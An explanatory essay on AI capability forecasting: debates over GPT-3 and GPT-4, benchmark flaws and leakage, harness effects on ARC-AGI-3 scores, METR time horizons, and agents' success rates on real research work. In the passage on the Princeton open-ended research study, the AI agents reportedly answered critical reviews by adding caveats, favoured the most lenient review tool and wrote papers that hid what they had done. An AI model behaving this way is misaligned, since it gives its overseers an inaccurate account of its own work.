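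Journalists were just as divided, sometimes within one headline, as in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020).

### A new ability or a bigger GPT-2?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen thought GPT-3 was important because OpenAI had changed so little except the size. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a simple network becomes more intelligent when developers give it more data and computing power. A model that predicts text first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar. Its remaining errors occur where a good prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. To keep improving, the model has to learn those things too.

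Gwern said the idea that a model could learn to reason by training on text had always sounded to him like a magic trick. Training might have required more text than exists, or the model might have kept picking up facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind after GPT-3 because he had expected the gains from size to be shrinking by then, and they weren't. He still couldn't say what a larger model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who could.

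The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper "a disappointing paper". GPT-2 had shown that making transformers bigger worked surprisingly well, and he thought GPT-3 only repeated the point at a larger scale. He also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, one example helped, but he saw little gain from adding more. The arithmetic prompts included 50 worked examples, and he asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49.

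The arithmetic test was a poor choice for the reason he gave, but another test is better evidence against his view. In that test, GPT-3 had to remove stray punctuation and spaces from inside a word. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt, since such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text. nostalgebraist found this result more impressive than the SuperGLUE one, but thought it showed little about language understanding as a whole.

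A commenter replied to nostalgebraist that the GPT-2 researchers had predicted that scaling up would bring more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. He answered that he would have predicted the improvement too, by extending the trend. Both reactions can be right, since Gwern had expected the trend to bend and so had good reason to change his mind, while someone already confident that it would continue learned little from GPT-3.

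nostalgebraist also expected that people with a practical job to do would always prefer fine-tuning. That turned out wrong, since most people who use language models today just type what they want. By November 2021, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, thought that nearly everyone else was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

Gwern was right to expect further gains, although developers achieved them not only by making models larger but also by training them on human ratings of their answers and, later, on problems with checkable solutions. But in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) wrongly expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and its rivals rushed to follow. Gwern later called his prediction the most important one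 he had gotten wrong.

### The failures Marcus and Davis collected

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. They published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). In one, the prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more".

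Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were not trying to estimate how often GPT-3 failed. nostalgebraist pointed out that, by their own account, their prompts were not a representative sample, and they had dropped some that got reasonable answers in earlier trials. A collection like this proves that a system is unreliable, but it can't show whether the system fails on 5% of such questions or 80%.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and described the results in *My Bet*. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered all six correctly, along with nine older prompts that GPT-2 had failed.

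| What the prompt tested | GPT-3, 2020 | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether grape juice is dangerous | wrong | right | right |
| Getting a wide table through a doorway | wrong | right | right |
| Whether a lawyer can wear a bathing suit to court | wrong | half right | right |
| Buying a present that someone already has | wrong | wrong | right |
| Where clothes left at the dry cleaner's are | wrong | right | right |
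| Stirring lemonade with a cigarette | wrong | right | right |

Critics repeatedly found simple tasks that a model failed and took the failures as a sign that it lacked real intelligence. Each time, a bigger model of the same kind could do the tasks a year or two later. Alexander expected this pattern to continue. He accepted that Marcus might still be right that something was missing, but thought none of the examples had identified it.

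In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retried only the questions the old version got wrong, so he could not notice any answers that had got worse. GPT-3's answers also varied from one attempt to the next. An unchanged model that answers such questions correctly 60% of the time will seem to fix 60% of its failures on a second try. When Davis reran the full set of questions, he found a smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

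OpenAI might also have trained the later models on the published failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised this suspicion after GPT-3 began giving the same sensible reply every time to a question it had once answered with rambling nonsense. Alexander had tried a similar question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of such training. The GPT-4 tester reworded a couple of prompts and got equally good answers. Both checks were small, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training data.

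Marcus replied that the general problem remained even though the specific mistakes were gone, and offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. He soon pointed to errors on questions such as which word comes third in a sentence. Readers of the GPT-4 test attributed some of these errors to how the model splits text into tokens rather than to a lack of reasoning.

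The record counts against treating any particular failure as a permanent limit. It counts less against Marcus's broader claim that the models were unreliable, because GPT-4 still made things up. One reader of the GPT-4 test proposed a way to settle the argument. If some class of problems is beyond these models, a critic should already be able to write a benchmark for it that each new model will fail.

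### Gato and "the game is over"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, which extended the same approach beyond text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned all their data, including words, patches of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints, into one long sequence of tokens. A single transformer learned to predict the next word or action. It could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same parameters for every task.

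DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks by having it imitate recordings of experts. On over 450 of these tasks, Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the expert's level. Most of the experts were other AI programs, each trained by trial and error on its own task, so someone first had to build a specialist for nearly everything Gato could do.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior researchers, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that it was now all about scale. He said the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and faster, with better memory and more kinds of data. His claim that the game was over went further than this list supported, since many researchers regarded memory as an unsolved problem in its own right.

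Critics objected that Gato's skills did not seem to help one another, which made it more like hundreds of separate programs than a general intelligence. The Atari results lend this some support. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games, while a version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the human average in 44. If learning to control a robot arm and caption pictures had made Gato better at games, it should have done better than the Atari-only version. But Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot, and it may have been too small for so many tasks. DeepMind also kept four tasks out of the training and found that Gato's other training helped it learn some of them, though not the Atari game Boxing.

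De Freitas's claim was never tested in the form he made it, because nobody trained a much larger Gato. According to Gwern, ChatGPT's success ended the project because Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and having DeepMind work on a rival language model, Gemini.

That spring, the typical forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI moved from the early 2040s to around 2030. To qualify, a single system had to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common sense, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Gato was relevant because it combined language with games, though Montezuma's Revenge was not among its 23 successes. Gato can't account for the whole change, because Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had both appeared in April.

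### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within days, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had used an early version of GPT-4 for months and thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI.

Microsoft researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" they put less weight on standard benchmarks and invented unusual tasks, much as a psychologist might. They asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line of the proof rhyming. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs out in a grid on top of the book. They also had it draw a unicorn using a programming language for technical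 diagrams. To check that it hadn't copied the drawing, they deleted the horn from the code, and GPT-4 put one back in the right place.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 with unusual requests, which are harder to answer from memory, so a success is more informative. But the researchers chose the tasks and judged most of the answers themselves, and one striking answer doesn't show how often GPT-4 would succeed. On short sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, where they did measure accuracy, GPT-4 got only 58% right when it had to answer at once, although it did far better when it wrote out the steps.

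Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because OpenAI had continued to train GPT-4 before releasing it. Bubeck later said in a talk that the unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained the model to be safer. So when someone tried the same prompt on the released model, the quality of the drawing neither confirmed nor refuted Microsoft's result. Marcus made the related complaint that nobody could predict which problems GPT-4 would solve unless they knew what OpenAI had trained it on, and readers quoted him under *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

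### Was AGI already here?

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further than Microsoft had in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable, but that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for any calculation. They argued that current models were likewise already general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to follow instructions for something new. They considered the last most important because it let a model do things its designers had never thought of.

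Marcus (2023), writing with Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that this lowered the standard for AGI. After consulting two of the people who coined the term, they had settled on a standard that required AGI to be reliable as well as flexible. The models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or avoid inventing facts. They also argued that being useful for many purposes was not enough, because graphics chips have many uses and nobody calls them intelligent.

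The two sides agreed about much of the evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged at the outset that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They treated these as flaws in a general intelligence, whereas Marcus and Davis treated them as reasons not to call the models general intelligences. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it was about which properties the term "general intelligence" requires.

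They did disagree about one matter of fact. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that has a measurable result. Marcus and Davis gave cross-examining a witness and understanding a whole book as counterexamples, and they had the stronger case for the models of 2023. Some of their other evidence has not held up. They cited the models' trouble with multiplying large numbers, which later models can do by writing and running a short program. They also argued that leading systems in areas such as robotics made little use of transformers, but Gato, a transformer, had already controlled a robot arm, and transformers have since become common in robotics.

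### Do abilities appear suddenly?

OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 for comparison. The largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10% of three-digit addition problems, while the full model solved 80%. Researchers began to call an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it, large models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. If abilities do emerge this way, the next model could have a valuable or dangerous one without warning.

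Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in AI models' scores often result from how the tests are scored. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain, a long sum normally counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. If the scoring gives partial credit and the test includes some easier sums, the improvement looks gradual.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is p. If errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

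| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time, but the first increase adds 9 points to the success rate and the last adds 25. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think progress had suddenly sped up.

GPT-3's accuracy on longer additions fell faster than a constant error rate per digit would predict. It solved 80% of three-digit additions, which implies about 93% accuracy per digit if errors were independent and equally likely at each digit. At that rate, it should have solved about 69% of five-digit additions, but Brown and colleagues measured roughly 10%. GPT-3 was evidently less accurate at each digit in longer sums, so the number of steps explains only part of the drop.

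Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the finding cast doubt on the idea that superintelligent abilities could suddenly emerge. It means that a developer who measures the separate steps may be able to predict an improvement. But going from 11% to 60% is a real change for someone who needs the whole job done. The developer can only watch for that change after working out which steps the job requires.

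## Does a high test score show that a system can do the work?

A high score shows that a system gave the right answers on one test. To use the score as evidence about timelines, an observer has to infer what else the system can do. People often make this inference about each other, and it usually works. Someone who has passed a bar exam can generally read a lease, notice that a page is missing and ask the client for it, although the exam tested none of this.

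In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against confusing a machine's performance with competence. If a person captions a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park", we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one and whether it is edible. Image-labelling programs of the time could write the caption but could not answer any of those questions.

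Current models answer Brooks's questions easily, so his example is out of date, but the same kind of gap still appears in less obvious places. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research on language models that passed tests of a concept and then failed to use it correctly. The ring attack on KataGo exposed a similar gap in Go programs.

Observers also tend to assume that tasks people find hard must require more ability. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, argued in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that the order is often reversed for machines. Computers could already play draughts as well as an adult, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort and underrate how much computation they take. Abstract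 reasoning is recent, and people find it hard even when it takes little computation. The pattern was still visible in 2026, when models did well at competition mathematics but robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, a figure that Margondai and colleagues take from Stanford HAI.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed measuring something else. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises Chollet's objection to ordinary benchmarks: they measure skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his definition is:

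intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it has learned from since. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed ten examples is more intelligent than the one that needed a thousand. Language models probably do poorly by this standard. According to Margondai and colleagues, a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and developers train models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

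Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the puzzles are new and the rules use simple ideas such as counting and symmetry, memorised facts should help little. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes. The strongest AI systems scored under 5% when that version came out in 2025.

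An employer may not care how a system acquired its skills. If a developer can train it at great expense for every task in a job, it can do the job without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. His measure is more useful to a forecaster, who needs to know how well a system will do work it wasn't trained to do.

### Broken and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report or feature request, changes the project's code, and succeeds if the new code passes a set of automatic tests. For a long time, companies quoted it more often than any other coding benchmark. OpenAI helped create it by paying programmers to pick out problems that were clear and fair.

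In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that isn't in the bug report. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data.

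These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The auditors found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The real limit is higher because some correct solutions happen to pass. A model may exceed that limit by remembering the published fix, including details that nobody could work out from the bug report. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale could therefore come from better memory, with no improvement in programming.

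Margondai and colleagues cite more direct evidence of memorisation. Researchers showed models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for others, although both sets of reports should have been about equally helpful.

Older tests have similar faults. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU have errors in the answer key. Krakauer fitted a curve to the best MMLU scores over time and found that it levelled off at 94%, which is roughly the score that a model that knew all the right answers would get with such errors in the key.

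Mistakes of this kind will be harder to catch as the questions get harder. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) expect that people will increasingly struggle to write questions that challenge the best models, or to check the answers. They propose that models set questions for each other and look for errors in each other's answers, while people settle only narrow disputes, such as whether one step of a proof follows from the previous one. Checking one step is much easier than checking a whole 50-page proof, but an accepted answer may still contain an error that no model spotted.

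### How much of a score belongs to the harness?

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, came out in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

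On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text a model can take into account at one time). In a long game, the harness affects how much of the record of moves and results the model can still use when choosing its next move.

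OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), an article in The Next Web, objected to treating the 99.9% score as a property of the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, and by that measure the best of these scores doubled in six weeks, from Opus 5's 30.16%. Comparing 30.16% with 99.9% would suggest that it had more than tripled.

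The higher score is still informative. Both runs used the same model, so the OpenAI harness cannot have given Astra any knowledge of the games. It probably stopped Astra from losing track of what it had already discovered, which suggests that many of the failures in the run that scored 62.7% were failures of memory. A customer whose product includes the same memory features benefits from them too. But the 99.9% score is a less reliable guide to how Astra will do in a job where those features are missing or don't suit the work.

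Even the higher score did not show whether Astra was generally intelligent, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests check whether a program does certain things, but not whether anyone would want to keep the code. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing tests and being accepted in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers worked on three of the projects the benchmark draws on.

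They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some solutions were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the problem.

Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores on the automatic tests.

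The models in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected normally reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore did not conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. But the result does show that code can pass the benchmark without being finished work, even when the problem comes from a real project.

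The need for automatic scoring also affects which tasks benchmarks include. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are clearly defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, the goal changes halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

### Agents at work in AI companies

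Until 2026 there was little public data on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) supplied some for the company's own research staff. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which makes the success rates too high if many of those were failures.

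In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction was important, as people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months.

In November OpenAI followed this with an update. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

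| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may give them more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But they may also come to trust the agents with harder tasks of the same length, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

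The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared data of this kind with what benchmarks would have led people to expect. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. Naam's comparison, published in November 2026, went as follows:

1. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Naam used 80%.
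2. To estimate the horizon of the newest models, he used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models that METR had tested, five extra points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon.
3. He then looked for the length of task at which agents inside the companies succeeded 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

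The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. They implied that agents could reliably do tasks of roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's table gives an answer similar to Naam's. Success in October fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. Fitting the sort of S-shaped curve that METR uses to those two points, and extending it to shorter tasks, gives 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes.

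Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI reported because he allowed for failures the agent didn't cause. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes the tools it relies on break. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 72% of all tasks has completed 80% of the possible ones. Adjusting for this raises the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Naam found that the size of this adjustment made little difference to his overall conclusions.

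Whether such failures should be removed is debatable. They should be if the question is what the model can do with a fair task. But if the question is how much work a company can hand over, unclear requests and broken tools are part of the job, and a good employee deals with many of them by asking a question.

### How large is the gap really?

Part of the gap comes from the people METR uses for comparison. METR says its two-hour tasks would take two hours for a new hire or a contractor who knows little about the project. An experienced employee who knows the code can be much faster, up to ten times as fast according to an estimate that Naam cites. A repair that takes such an employee 12 minutes could therefore count as a two-hour task in METR's tests.

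If OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who know the code, the two scales measure different things. Correcting for the full factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. OpenAI's September post describes only the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. Naam replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold. They are, but a model's time horizon grows by repeated doubling, so a factor of ten accounts for more than three of the five doublings he found.

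The size of the gap also depends on the choice of 80% as the success rate. Margondai and colleagues report that in METR's data, the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The difference appears to be greater at OpenAI, where the same curve through the October figures reaches 50% at a little over two hours, about eight times the task length at 80%. If these rough figures are right, the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's real tasks would be about half as large at 50% success as at 80%.

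OpenAI's agents evidently fail at a fair number of 15-minute tasks while finishing some that would take a person half a day. Task length therefore predicts an agent's success less well on real work than on benchmarks. A short task may depend on something a researcher said in a meeting, and a long one may be routine and come with clear instructions.

The success rate to use depends on what happens after a failure. A researcher who can immediately see that an experiment has crashed may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* suggests that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more, and the length of such tasks that an agent could handle would be shorter than Naam's figures.

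Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. This claim is less secure than the comparison of levels, because researchers may have given the agents harder work each month. That would have slowed measured progress even if the agents were improving as fast as the benchmarks implied.

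The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, does worse in Naam's comparison. Its original version overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Naam notes that AI 2027 used METR's definition of task length and warned that it might differ a lot from real working time.

### Agents as independent researchers

Tests of AI research usually give the agent a goal with a score attached, such as making a program run faster. Stanford HAI's 2025 report, as cited by Margondai and colleagues, gives results for one such test, RE-Bench. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Even with 32 hours, someone else had chosen the problem and decided what counted as success.

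Peter Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton, removed some of that help in July 2026. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes their study. Two teams of researchers with unpublished papers wrote down the main questions their papers addressed. AI agents then had six days to investigate each question and write their own paper. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents produced.

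According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for running the model, plus computing time on graphics chips. They read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the design of the experiments and said that the results did not support some of the conclusions and that the writing hid what the agents had done. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

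The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course much afterward. When automatic reviews of their drafts found serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool.

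Neither agent spent even half its budget, and one announced seven hours before the deadline that it had finished, so running out of money or time was not the immediate cause of failure. But six days is far less than the human authors had, and some of the skipped work might have needed weeks.

Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of tackling the question. These problems make the exact scores doubtful, but they don't explain why the AI left money unspent and abandoned promising ideas early, both of which are visible in the logs. The result applies to the models of mid-2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since.

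Some OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's report described a similar weakness in November. They said that agents still lacked "research taste" and that people had to check the agents' output closely before committing large amounts of computing power to it.

### What scores on different tests have in common

There is also good evidence that benchmarks measure something broader than the ability to pass each one. Models that score well in mathematics usually score well in programming too. If every high score came from preparation for a particular test, the two scores would be only weakly related.

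Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. He had enough data to compare eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and programming. Scores were positively correlated for all 28 pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

He then applied principal component analysis to the scores of the 19 models that had results on the same five benchmarks. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Its eigenvalue was 4.50, and the eigenvalues for five standardised tests add up to 5, so it captured 90% of the variation. In tests of human mental abilities, the first component typically captures 40–60%, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% across 591 language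 models and 12 benchmarks.

A general ability that helped the models on all the tests would produce a common factor, but there are other explanations. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, later models tend to do better than earlier ones at everything. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on much of the same text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

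Comparing models of about the same age reduces the effect of time. Krakauer compared eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 on four benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among them. This is hard to explain by release date alone, and it supports the idea that the tests draw on a shared ability, or at least that the models share training that helps across many tests.

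Among models released after September 2024, the figure was 64%. Krakauer thinks newer models are becoming more specialised, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling a wide range of facts. But the group contained only four models, so the figure could easily be due to chance.

All of these correlations are between tests, so they cannot show how well test scores predict success at work. OpenAI's figures offer a little evidence on that, since its agents became more successful at real research tasks in the same months that benchmark scores rose. But success varied so much by task that a research manager could not have used a single overall score to decide which jobs to hand over. The agents could monitor a training run on their own 79% of the time, but succeeded at only 35% of attempts to launch one and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.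 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports intermediate rates for broader categories of work, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

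## How is a rate of progress calculated from successive systems?

To calculate a rate of progress, a forecaster needs comparable scores for systems released years apart, and most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to provide them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would both do so well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, that the test could not distinguish them.

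Researchers have two main ways around this problem. METR's time horizon uses one set of tasks that take humans anywhere from seconds to many hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, each useful for only a year or two, into a single scale.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR keeps a running chart of its results, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and produces each one in the same way:

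1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, it estimates a time.
2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

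The curve in the third step has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those values imply a β of about 0.41, so the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed at 63% of two-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. The 50% horizon was a record at the time, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so someone who measured progress at 80% success would have seen almost none.

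A model with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to finish a task that takes a person that long, and the figure doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in 12 hours.

The line in the fifth step has the formula log₂ h = a + d/D, where d is the release date in days, D is the doubling time and a is a constant. A straight line on this chart means that horizons grow by the same percentage in each period. Lee lists several of METR's estimates, from which it is easy to work out how long each doubling took:

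| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

Progress seems to speed up in every row, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, each doubling since GPT-5 took about eight months, and progress had slowed sharply. If it was 66 hours, each doubling took about six weeks. METR fits a line through many models instead of comparing neighbouring ones, because a single bad estimate affects the line much less.

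### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The horizon has to double log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times, so the wait is 3.8 times the doubling time. METR (2026) calculated three doubling times, one each for models released since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019.

| Models used | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date reached |
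|---|---|---|---|
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 340 days | January 2027 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 500 days | June 2027 |
| since 2019 | about 196 days | about 750 days | February 2028 |

The dates are more than a year apart, although the calculations differ only in their first year of data. A longer period includes more models, so one odd result matters less, but a shorter period is better if companies have permanently changed how they build models. That may have happened around the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model. The chart alone can't show whether a steep recent stretch is a new trend or a temporary burst.

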